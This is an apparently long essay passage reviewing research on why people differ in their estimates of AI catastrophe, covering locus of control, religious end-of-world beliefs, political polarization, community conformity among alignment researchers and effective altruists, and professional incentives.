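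This defence also undermines the original result, because Kay and colleagues had used pleasant memories too. A 2008 pilot study had suggested that the task lowered people's sense of control, but Hoogeveen and colleagues found no sign of that among their 829 participants. They also cite seven experiments by van Elk, a co-author, and Lodder, which found no evidence that several ways of threatening control were effective. A 2015 meta-analysis of 55 studies had put the average effect of such threats on people's search for order at *r* = 0.24. Van Elk and Lodder reanalysed it, allowing for unpublished studies that found nothing, and lowered the figure to 0.19. The remaining effect is much smaller than the ones in Rutjens's early experiments.

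The evidence best supports the version of the theory about lasting differences between people. Americans who felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God. In a random pair of Americans, the one who felt less in control would be the stronger believer about 57% of the time, ignoring ties. There was no such relation among the Dutch. Hoogeveen and colleagues suggest that faith in government or science may meet the need for control there instead, but they did not measure either. Even among Americans, belief could reduce the sense of control rather than result from a lack of it, since people who think God decides what happens have reason to think they decide less themselves.

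### Who feels in control, and what they think of AI

Locus of control is a person's general belief about what determines the course of their life. People with an internal locus think their own actions do, while people with an external locus credit luck, fate or powerful people. On the simplest reading of compensatory control, people with an external locus should have more faith in AI because they have a greater need for something else to keep order.

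Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues (2025), in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, surveyed 316 people from the UK and 323 from Arab populations. They found, by contrast, that people with a more internal locus of control were more accepting of AI, meaning they saw more personal and social benefits in it. The survey's scenarios also varied in whether people could choose an alternative to AI. If the need for control mattered a great deal, people should be less accepting of AI when they have no alternative, but having one made only a limited difference.

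A survey of 562 British and Arab adults, *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users’ Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors*, found that people with an internal locus of control viewed AI's contribution to well-being more positively. The results of *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* were in the same direction. Perhaps people who feel in charge of their lives see AI as a tool they can control.

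Of these measures, perceived social benefits are the closest to what people expect AI to do for humanity, but someone who expects such benefits may still have a high p(doom). Well-being is narrower, since it concerns how AI affects the people who use it.

Willingness to let AI take charge is a different attitude, and may even be more common in the opposite kind of person. In a survey published in 2024, researchers asked 1,150 people how comfortable they were with AI managing various kinds of work. People with a weaker internal locus of control were more comfortable in almost every field. Compensatory control would predict this, but people who have never felt in charge may also have less control to give up, and may hand it to a machine without necessarily expecting much good to come of it.

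Lacking control is also different from not knowing what will happen. A passenger can't steer the plane but may know when it will land. Intolerance of uncertainty is the tendency to find not knowing itself distressing. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* suggests that it feeds fear of AI, but even if it does, it may not raise people's p(doom). A person who badly needs an answer could settle on a confident reassurance as easily as on a confident prediction of disaster, because either would end the uncertainty.

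### Faith in a machine's predictions

AI could also become an outside source of order in a more literal way, if people treat it as an oracle. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this on 1,305 people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always held $1. Some participants heard that the second held $3 if an AI system had predicted they would take it alone, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both, though no AI was actually making predictions. Since the contents could no longer change, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet in the first two experiments, between 41% and 45% of the people who heard about an AI took only the second box, compared with 15% to 26% of those who heard that a random device had decided the contents.

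The "futures" in the paper's title are participants' own next choices, so the results don't directly show what people expect for humanity. They also don't suggest a special faith in machines. When Naito and Shirado used everyday scenarios such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the same pattern if a human expert had made the prediction, 27% if an AI had, and 11% if there was no prediction. People who liked AI were no more likely than others to give up the dollar. Views on free will weren't related to that choice either, although one might expect a concern with control to show up there.

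Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their investing, supposedly from an AI, astrology and a personality test. People who believed more in the paranormal found the AI's predictions more valid, by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale for every point on the paranormal questionnaire. Questionnaire scores ran from 15 to 95, with a standard deviation of 20, so a fairly typical difference between two people would shift the validity rating by 0.4 points. Liking AI made about as much difference. Those who trusted the AI's predictions also tended to trust the horoscope, perhaps out of superstition, or perhaps because some people rate everything highly.

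The content of the predictions mattered more. Lee and colleagues randomly gave half the participants good news about their investing and the other half bad news. Those who received bad news rated it 1.2 points less valid, whatever its supposed source. Motivated reasoning would produce this result, and if people discounted forecasts of extinction in the same way, they would err towards optimism. But the participants may also have had honest reasons to think well of their own investing, and people have no comparable experience of human extinction to help them judge a forecast of it.

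## Do religious people expect different things from AI?

Surveys don't show that religious people are simply more afraid of AI, or more hopeful about it, than everyone else. But many already have beliefs about how the world will end, and these could shape what they expect from AI more directly than a need for control does. How they respond to global dangers depends partly on who they think will end the world.

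Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, studied such beliefs in more detail than earlier researchers, who had mostly asked whether people thought the end was near. In six pilot studies with 2,079 Americans and Canadians, they developed a questionnaire that scored five beliefs separately: how soon the end will come, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will, how much influence the respondent has over it, and whether it will be good or bad. They publicly registered their hypotheses and planned analysis, then in mid-2025 gave the questionnaire to 1,409 American Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people.

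Nearly a third of these people believed the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited for religious variety, so the share may differ in the country as a whole, but StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports national polls in which 29% to 39% of Americans think they are living in the end times. These figures don't measure p(doom), because not everyone who expects the end of the world expects extinction. In DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), Billet explained that some people mean the collapse of civilisation, or its transformation into something better.

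Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as spending 10% of the country's GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

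Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who expected the world to end soon rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who thought humans would cause the end also rated the risks as more severe, while those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. Each response is reasonable given the belief behind it, since people may be able to prevent a disaster of their own making, but no government could prevent one caused by God.

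Religious participants were as likely as nonreligious ones to think that humans play an important part in the fate of the species. But evangelical Protestants and Muslims tended to believe that God will cause the end and that it will be a good thing, and evangelicals expected it sooner than other Christians did. Evangelicals could therefore see AI as more dangerous because they think the end is near, yet be less willing to support doing anything about it because they believe God will cause it.

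People who expected the end to be good tolerated more risk but also supported more extreme measures, which puzzled the researchers. But one of those measures was overthrowing the government, which might appeal to anyone who hopes for a transformed world, whatever risk it was meant to address.

Anxious temperament does not explain these results. The five beliefs still predicted people's responses after the researchers controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, and separate checks on conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism did not change the pattern. According to StudyFinds, end-of-world beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variance in how severe people thought the risks were. Neuroticism accounts for roughly a tenth as much of the variance in attitudes to AI. But some of the link between end-of-world beliefs and perceived severity is almost true by definition, since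 someone who expects the world to end within decades can hardly rate nuclear war or a pandemic as a minor threat.

It is less certain how far these findings apply to AI. Petrova and StudyFinds both describe the results for all five kinds of risk together. The technological category also included disinformation, and only about 280 people would have answered questions about that category. Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime see risks such as AI as more severe, but a severity rating doesn't measure how likely they think a catastrophe is.

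Religion could also affect how willing people are to believe a forecast of extinction. In two of the five studies in *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine*, by Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, firm believers in an immortal soul were less resistant than other people to an article forecasting humanity's end. In the other three, thinking about symbolic immortality, such as living on through one's children or work, made believers in the soul more resistant to scientific evidence for such a forecast. People who hope to survive only in the memory of later generations would lose even that if humanity died out, so they have a motive for AI optimism.

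### Wary of AI but asking it for advice

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys on religiosity and AI. In a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans, more religious people were more anxious about AI. Among 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more inclined to see AI as a threat. The abstract gives no effect sizes, and even a correlation of about 0.06 would be statistically significant in the Chilean sample.

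The American survey also tested three possible reasons for the link. Religious people may have less progressive moral views, believe that God created humans in his own image, or object to "playing God", meaning humans taking over powers that belong to God or nature. According to the study, social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may play a part.

People can disapprove of AI for these reasons without expecting a disaster. Someone who thinks it blasphemous to build an artificial mind could object just as strongly to a harmless one. Some believers may expect such arrogance to end badly, but a survey would have to ask about that separately.

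Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) found what looks like the opposite in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*. They asked 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 in September how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot. People who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 in March and 0.33 in September. Both correlations are larger than any between neuroticism and attitudes to AI in the studies above. The link remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics.

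Most of the link between being religious and seeking moral advice from AI seems to have little to do with AI. Religious participants sought moral advice more often in general, including from 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI. Accounting for this habit reduced the link by 81% in March and 66% in September. Religious people also tended to regard chatbots as more of a moral authority, but in September that difference was no longer significant after controls for age, politics and the other background factors.

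The questionnaire may also have inflated the correlations. Participants used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", to report how often they prayed, attended services and asked a chatbot for advice, and some people tend to give high answers on any such scale. When Zheng and colleagues instead used participants' ratings of how religious they were, the correlations fell to 0.21 and 0.27.

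The two papers are compatible because one measured fear of AI and the other measured use of it. Someone can think companies should never have built chatbots and still ask one whether to forgive a brother. Religious institutions have been wary too. Zheng and colleagues mention an AI "priest" on the website Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of its launch, after a public backlash.

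Barna's *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* found that some people were both hopeful and worried about AI. Barna, a company that researches faith and culture, surveyed 1,514 American adults in November 2025. Among practising Christians, 62% thought AI was making the world a better place, compared with 53% of all adults, while 57% of both groups called AI a threat. Barna classed 19% of practising Christians as seeing both high opportunity and high risk in AI, compared with 10% of non-practising Christians and 7% of people with no faith. People who tend to agree with survey statements would also fall into that category, so the difference may partly reflect how practising Christians answer surveys.

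Clergy were more worried than their congregations. In a separate Barna survey of 442 Protestant pastors in December 2025, 72% called AI a threat, although 55% also said it was making the world better. Practising Christians overall were no more worried than the average American, which suggests that faith by itself does not make people fear AI. In a study of students, Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate and slightly positive feelings about AI, while nonbelievers had the most varied and intense feelings.

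AI may also affect religion. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) compared surveys of more than two million people in 68 countries between 2006 and 2019 with the number of industrial robots in each country. The importance of religion to people fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots and hardly changed in countries with few. They found similar links among American cities, among 69,021 New Zealanders over 11 years, and among employees of an Indonesian organisation that was introducing AI.

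Jackson and colleagues suggest that people partly rely on God for help with problems that humans can't solve, and that AI makes fewer problems look unsolvable. In their experiment, people read about three advances in AI or three other scientific developments, then rated the effect on their faith. According to Chicago Booth's summary, reading about AI weakened religious conviction more. But people may not judge such an effect well, and it may not last.

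If working with AI does weaken faith, this could also help explain why religious people are warier of AI. Those who are still religious would tend to have the least experience with it, and unfamiliar technology often seems more threatening. But in Zheng's samples, the people who prayed most also asked chatbots for moral advice most often, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

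### Is belief in AI doom or utopia a religion?

Critics sometimes say that extreme expectations about AI are religious, even when atheists hold them. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) discusses whether the AI threat is a modern religious myth. Some believers also see a connection, but they think it supports their faith. Higgins (2026), in *AI Has a God Problem*, reports on Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina who preaches that AI is part of the end times foretold in the Book of Revelation. Hutchinson says that when people hear predictions of doom, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right".

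The scholarly version of the argument owes much to *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), by the religion scholar Robert Geraci. Early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world. They expected God to overthrow their oppressors, create a perfect new world and raise the righteous in glorified bodies. Geraci found much the same story in popular books by AI and robotics researchers. These writers disliked the frailty of the human body, and expected intelligent machines to transform the world and people to escape death by copying their minds into computers. They believed evolution or technological progress, rather than God, made this inevitable.

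Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, distinguishes between explicit and implicit religiosity about AI. It is explicit when people start belief systems around AI, and implicit when they only come to think of AI as godlike, perhaps after seeing many images that present it as all-powerful. Most AI optimists and pessimists could at most be implicitly religious, which is much harder to establish because they would deny it.

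Geraci's comparison fits optimists better than pessimists. The Christian apocalypse ends with the faithful being saved, while the extinction that pessimists fear would save nobody. Pessimists also tend to call for treaties and regulation, whereas the Americans in Billet's survey who expected God to end the world were less willing to support measures against global risks. In that respect, pessimists are more like people who expect humans to cause the end. The comparison does fit those who think AI will bring either paradise or extinction, depending on what people do in the next few years, because that choice resembles a last judgement.

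Some of the resemblance comes from the subject itself. Any forecast of human extinction has to include an ending and a cause, and anyone who believes it will think the matter urgent. Writers also borrow imagery from their culture, as atomic scientists did with the Doomsday Clock. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) considers Christian millenarian movements, which expected an imminent transformation of the world, the closest premodern match to predictions of technological apocalypse. The essay calls the psychological effects on believers "remarkably similar" but does not equate the two. Similar effects don't prove a similar cause, because anyone who expects to die soon, for religious or technical reasons, may become frightened or give up on long-term plans.

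Researchers would need evidence about people, not only texts, to show that religion and AI expectations have a common psychological source. They could follow the same people for years, as the New Zealand study did, and ask them about both subjects. If AI meets a need that religion used to meet, people who lose their faith should later adopt extreme expectations about AI more often than lifelong nonbelievers who know as much about the technology. The researchers would have to specify in advance whether they predict that former believers will expect doom or utopia, or the hypothesis would be as hard to refute as compensatory control.

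Researchers could also ask people with equal knowledge of AI how near the end of the world feels, and then ask them for the probabilities of several unrelated disasters, such as an AI catastrophe, a supervolcano and an asteroid strike. A general readiness to expect the apocalypse should raise all of these estimates, while an argument about AI should raise only the AI estimate.

An experiment could separate the effect of apocalyptic imagery from the effect of the argument itself. Half the participants would read a case for AI risk as a story in which a few people foresee the destruction of a corrupt world, and the rest would read the same case in the dry language of engineering failures. If the story was more persuasive than the dry version only to people who already held apocalyptic beliefs, that would suggest they were responding to a familiar religious narrative.

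There is little evidence that fear of AI catastrophe replaces belief in a religious apocalypse. Nonreligious people in Billet's survey felt that the end of the world was further off than religious people did, so they don't generally seem to replace the religious apocalypse with a secular one. But that average is weak evidence about the small minority with a very high p(doom), who may be unusual in many ways. Experts on the LEAP panel also rated an AI catastrophe as more likely when they had to assume faster progress. A need for an apocalypse could have raised all their estimates, but it doesn't explain why the estimates were higher when the assumed progress was faster.

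Secular beliefs can also be compared to religious ones. Hughes (2008) argues that revolutionary socialism and fascism made the same kind of promises as religious millennial movements, while claiming to rest on science, the people or the state. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* reports 95% confidence that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious narratives and that this should make them at least somewhat less credible, but expresses uncertainty about how much. It also discloses a distrust of anything that looks like a religious narrative, based on prior philosophical beliefs. Whether a belief's origin can discredit it is a separate question, and a reader who trusts religion might find the predictions more credible because of the same parallel.

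Defenders of AI forecasts often reply that secular forecasts, unlike articles of faith, can be proved wrong. Many of the steps behind a prediction of doom or utopia can be tested, such as how soon AI can do a certain job or whether a model deceives its testers. The final outcome is harder to check. Nobody would be left to confirm a forecast of extinction, and most people alive today will not find out whether life expectancy reaches 95 years by 2100.

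Religious predictions can also fail in public. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When nothing happened, many stopped believing the prediction, while others reinterpreted it. It therefore matters both whether people make predictions that could fail and how they respond when one does.

Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives a 20% probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2046, with the probability spread evenly over the 20 years. If nothing has happened by 2036 and there is no other relevant news, half of that probability is gone, and the forecaster should give about 11% for the remaining decade (0.10/0.90). The forecaster could also reasonably move the deadline to 2056 and stay at 20% if, for example, AI had progressed more slowly than expected. But if the forecaster did this every decade regardless of events, no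 length of time without a catastrophe could count against the prediction. The same is true of an optimist who always expects AI to end disease within 20 years.

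## Do people believe what their group believes about AI?

Like religious movements, the movements that have formed around AI offer their members company as well as a prophecy. People who follow the debate can join a side with its own heroes, jokes and opponents, and they may lose friends if they later change their minds. If this affects what they expect from AI, two equally calm and secular people could reach very different estimates because they belong to different groups.

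### Optimists, doomers and critics of hype

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen speaks for a group throughout *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), and many of the sentences begin "We believe". The manifesto says that more technology can solve any material problem, and it endorses accelerationism, the deliberate speeding up of technological development. It calls deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been delayed, "a form of murder". It also says that a "demoralization campaign" against technology has run for six decades under various names, including "existential risk". It ends with a list of patron saints. Max Olson, who shared the essay on Substack and largely agreed with it, asked whether the ideology was slowly becoming a religion.

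"Doomer" is mostly a name that opponents use. Many of the people it refers to would say they work on AI safety, or on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. In early 2024 the software company AE Studio, which also does alignment research, asked alignment researchers what the typical member of their field was like. The company's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they described themselves as highly intelligent, mathematically able, altruistic and unusually good at forming accurate beliefs. They also called their community small, insular and too dependent on a few leading thinkers. A language model condensed their answers, so the wording is not their own.

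Critics who regard talk of extinction as hype are less organised. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) attributes AI researchers' bold predictions to vague theory, the worldviews of people with a stake in the field, and the temptation to exploit the turmoil around AI. The critic in The Point's *Dispatches from the present* (2023) is more personal and claims "a very different disposition" from many people who worry about AI. The critic's reasons for distrusting them include Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and the money that Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave to AI risk research.

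Bad fiction has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. But people probably often judge claims by the sort of person who makes them, and the essay is unusually frank about doing so. Andreessen similarly writes that people who fear technology suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage.

Psychologists have measured related outlooks, such as the belief in progress that predicted life satisfaction in the Dutch survey. But holding an outlook is different from belonging to a group, since someone can believe in progress without having heard of Andreessen.

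### What Kahan found about risk and identity

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, used identity-protective cognition to explain why Americans disagree about risks such as climate change along political lines. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect how that person gets on with friends and colleagues. Each person therefore benefits from holding the opinion that suits their group, even if everyone would be better off if the groups agreed on the facts. Similarly, an engineer's p(doom) will hardly change the odds of extinction, but it may affect the engineer's social life.

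In 2012 Kahan and colleagues published a survey of 1,540 American adults in the journal *Nature Climate Change*. Respondents with the most scientific knowledge and numerical skill were the most divided about climate change. They should have been the least divided if people disagreed because they didn't understand the science.

*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017) reports an experiment with 1,111 people on how this might happen. Some participants saw made-up results for a skin cream. Among patients who used it, a rash improved in 223 and got worse in 75. Among patients who didn't, it improved in 107 and got worse in 21. The cream looks effective if you compare 223 with 107, but only 75% of its users got better, compared with 84% of the others. More numerate participants were better at spotting this.

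Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the effect of a handgun ban on crime. They were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill selectively, checking the figures more carefully when their first impression is unwelcome.

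Later researchers have not confirmed that numerate people are more biased. Persson and colleagues found little sign of it in a preregistered 2021 replication. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) reported a similar result in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*. The broader claim, that people judge evidence more favorably when it suits their side, has more support. Even that tendency may not come from group loyalty, since someone with good reasons to think that gun bans work might distrust a table that suggests otherwise, whatever their friends believe.

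The cleverest people in the AI debate are therefore not necessarily the most biased, but they may be no less biased than others. Both the safety community and the accelerationists pride themselves on their intelligence.

### Party and ideology

If AI becomes an issue like climate change, the American left and right will probably come to see its dangers differently. This has begun to happen. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry that AI will end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives who worry about this hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

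The Pew Research Center found that Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats from 2021 until the parties drew level in June 2025, according to *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). Democrats were more worried in three 2026 polls published by YouGov: *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026) and *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports the same from a September survey of 2,140 adults by the research centre AP-NORC.

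| Date | Pollster | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Pew, quoted in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| May 2026 | YouGov | AI is developing too fast | 77% | 68% |
| September 2026 | YouGov | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
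| September 2026 | AP-NORC, reported by Labow | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

The poll questions differ, so the table may exaggerate how fast the parties are moving apart. Even the two polls about AI's pace are not quite comparable. In AP-NORC's poll, 8% of all adults said AI was developing too slowly, compared with 2% in YouGov's, so the lower Republican figure in September may be partly due to different methods.

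Temperament can't easily explain the reversal, because a stable trait should have a stable effect. The personalities of liberals and conservatives probably didn't change much between 2023 and 2026, unless different people now call themselves liberal or conservative.

Politics is still a weak predictor, though it has become stronger. If we leave out moderates and assume equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the gap between 61% and 44% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 between ideology and concern. In 2023 the correlation was about 0.03 in the other direction. The gap between the parties on whether AI's risks are very serious corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. For comparison, neuroticism's correlations with attitudes to AI averaged about 0.12. In Travis M.'s October 2025 survey for Clearer Thinking, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about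 AI, but a correlation of 0.1 could easily fail to reach significance in a sample of about 400.

Identity-protective cognition could account for the change since 2023 if Americans now associate enthusiasm for AI with Donald Trump's administration. Liberals would then have a social reason to dislike AI, and conservatives a social reason to stay calm as it became more capable. But liberals could have reached the same view by honest reasoning, because the danger from AI depends partly on who regulates it, and someone who distrusts the government has reason to expect worse regulation. Many people also don't seem to rely on their party for their view of AI, since 39% of adults told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party to handle it well.

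The parties also disagree about AI policy, which is easy to confuse with disagreement about the risk. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Americans were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep a lead. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive of regulating AI. A Republican who opposes a slowdown may have the same p(doom) as a Democrat who wants one, but fear China more.

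### A community that misjudged itself

Parties are loose groups, and most of their members seldom think about AI. Group effects should be stronger in the small communities where people discuss AI risk every day. AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its funders have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Nearly all the participants found the survey through posts on two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum, so they may be more involved in the community than most of its members.

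Both groups scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, with the largest difference in neuroticism. AE Studio suggests that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to this work, but working on the risk of human extinction may also make people anxious. Age could also contribute, since most of the alignment researchers were under 30 and young people tend to score higher on neuroticism.

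About 18% of the researchers led alignment organisations, and this group included a cluster with very optimistic temperaments. People in the cluster agreed with statements, unrelated to AI, about seeing the glass as half full. Optimistic people can evidently devote their careers to preventing an AI catastrophe, perhaps because starting an organisation takes some faith that it will succeed.

AE Studio could also predict the researchers' positions from their personalities and moral values better than chance. More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and the best predictor of a researcher's answer was how much they valued liberty, ahead of neuroticism. This makes sense because a pause would restrict what companies can do, but it is weak evidence about what predicts p(doom).

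Participants also predicted what their community as a whole would answer. The effective altruists rated how promising different causes were on a five-point scale. They expected work on AI and other existential risks to average 4.43, but it averaged 3.84, and they ranked global health and animal welfare higher. They expected more than 40% to agree that causes concerning the long-term future should be EA's main focus, but only about 25% did.

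Part of this error may arise because AE Studio excluded people doing technical alignment work from the EA survey, while participants may have had them in mind when they thought of the whole community. The exclusion is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if every excluded person had given AI risk the top score, they would have to make up half the community to raise the average from 3.84 to 4.43.

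The alignment researchers made similar mistakes. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report that most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, within five years, but thought their colleagues did. The researchers were also more hopeful than they thought their colleagues were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrived. But they accurately judged which research directions their colleagues favoured. The answers about AGI are out of date after nearly three years of rapid progress, but people can misjudge their colleagues however capable AI is.

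These errors look more like pluralistic ignorance, in which people think their view is unusual when many others privately share it. AE Studio compares them to the opposite error, the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their view. When members of a community keep quiet about their doubts, the community sounds more worried than it is, and newcomers may adjust to an opinion that few people hold. Members may instead have been judging by where the money went, since AE Studio notes that funding matched the predicted priorities better than the actual ones.

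### Does the Bay Area raise estimates?

Many AI companies and much of the AI safety community are in the San Francisco Bay Area. In the EA Forum post *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) argues that social life there pushes risk estimates up. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, put the chance of doom at around 10%, but thought something had gone wrong when people gave figures such as 80% by 2070.

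Sempere observed that people who move to the Bay Area often come to see the risk from AI as higher, and suspected that leading figures there treat high estimates as a mark of rationality. If so, newcomers are under pressure to be persuaded. Taking people away from their usual surroundings also makes them more receptive to unusual ideas, whether true or false.

The other part would apply even if nobody felt any pressure. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no similar community has spent as long on the opposite case, because people who find the danger implausible usually work on something else. Someone who reads everything available and weighs it fairly will therefore find the case for danger stronger than it is. Another Samotsvety forecaster compared this to Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders of the faith have an answer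 to every common objection and few people work full time on the other side.

Sempere relied largely on personal experience from 2016 to 2019, and acknowledged that the community might have changed since. The observation about people who move also has other possible explanations. They may have moved because they were already growing more worried, or they may have learned something. In *Will AI end everything?*, the AI researcher Katja Grace recalls meeting Anna Salamon in Oakland in 2008, on Grace's first day in America. Salamon suggested that Grace drop everything and work on AI risk. Grace wasn't convinced, but promised to think about it, and was still thinking about it years later. The story fits Sempere's picture of how the community greets newcomers, but not the idea that they quickly give in.

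One reader a step removed from the Bay Area replied that people like them already allow for its influence. They find the insiders' arguments fairly persuasive, discount them for the reasons Sempere gives, and end up at about 5%. But their estimate still depends on the insiders' estimate. Someone who always takes a tenth of the insiders' figure will go from 5% to 8% if the insiders go from 50% to 80%.

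Estimates from a wider group are a more useful check. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also gave a median estimate of 5%. Most of them had no connection with the Bay Area's safety community, although many had probably come across its arguments. Their answers suggest that estimates of a few percent aren't peculiar to that community, but they give less support to an estimate of 80%.

Defenders of high estimates also reply that social pressure outside the Bay Area keeps estimates too low. Machines that kill everyone sound like science fiction, and in most offices a person who brings the subject up risks looking foolish. On this view, the Bay Area only removes that pressure. It may do so, but this doesn't show that the estimates there are right, since the community could also add pressure toward high ones.

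The same tests apply to accelerationists, many of whom also live in the Bay Area. Andreessen's firm grew in Silicon Valley, so it matters which circle a newcomer joins there. His manifesto offers a reading list "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations" and promises that its readers will become techno-optimists too. This is the one-sided supply of arguments that Sempere complained about. Accelerationists who began to fear extinction would also know that others might see their fear as *ressentiment*.

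There is some evidence that critics can face social penalties. According to the encyclopedia article *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published counterarguments to the manifesto, and Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter. One quarrel is weak evidence about a whole movement, and nobody seems to have surveyed accelerationists as AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers. The safety community may look more insular than its rivals partly because it has studied itself and published criticism of itself on its own forums.

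### Conformity, selection or trust

Members of a group may agree because they want to fit in (conformity), because people who already agreed chose to join (selection), or because they reasonably treat the views of well-informed colleagues as evidence (trust). Of these, only conformity is clearly motivated reasoning.

Selection certainly plays a part. The audience for Soares's talk at Harvard had a high p(doom) before it began. AE Studio found only four conservatives among the alignment researchers, and working on alignment is unlikely to explain why there were so few. There is less evidence of conformity. The effective altruists' private answers differed from what they thought their community believed. Any pressure to conform had therefore not made them fully adopt that view, though it may have affected what they said in public.

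Reasonable trust in colleagues can still lead a group to the wrong conclusion. Suppose a newcomer starts with a p(doom) of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and thinks a well-informed colleague is twice as likely to be alarmed if the danger is real as if it isn't. Five alarmed colleagues who reached their views independently would multiply the odds by 32, raising the newcomer's estimate to 63%. If all five were repeating the same essay, their alarm should count only once, and the estimate should rise to just under 10%. A newcomer who doesn't know where colleagues got their views could easily treat them as independent, even without any wish to fit in. Accelerationists who have all read the same writers could make the same mistake and end up with estimates that are too low.

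Researchers could tell these explanations apart by asking people for their p(doom) before they join a community, a year or two afterwards, and again if they leave. If selection is the explanation, their estimates should already be unusual before they join. If conformity is, their estimates should move toward the group's view and drift back once they have new friends. If people trust their colleagues' knowledge, their estimates should stay much the same after they leave, unless they learn something new. These people should also be influenced by equally well-informed people outside the group, whom someone trying to fit in would have little reason to heed.

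## Do jobs and money shift experts' estimates?

People can have incentives from their jobs, beyond friendship, to hold a particular belief. Those who build AI, study its dangers or write columns dismissing those dangers all earn money or standing from that work, and some would lose a lot if the other side turned out to be right.

### Who gains from which estimate

Developers gain if the risk looks low, because investors, customers and governments then give them more freedom to grow. AI companies also pay many employees partly in equity, which would lose value if governments halted the company's work. But someone who honestly concluded that the danger was small would have good reason to take such a job, so having one doesn't show how they reached that conclusion. Developers also know more than outsiders about how their systems behave, and they would die in a catastrophe along with everyone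 else.

Safety researchers face the opposite accusation, that their grants and influence depend on the danger looking serious. But many of them could earn more by building AI, and some began when the field had little money. The incentive also doesn't favour the highest possible estimate, because a funder who thought catastrophe was 99% certain whatever anyone did would have little reason to pay for research. A researcher who cared only about grants would choose a figure that alarmed people but still left some hope of preventing catastrophe.

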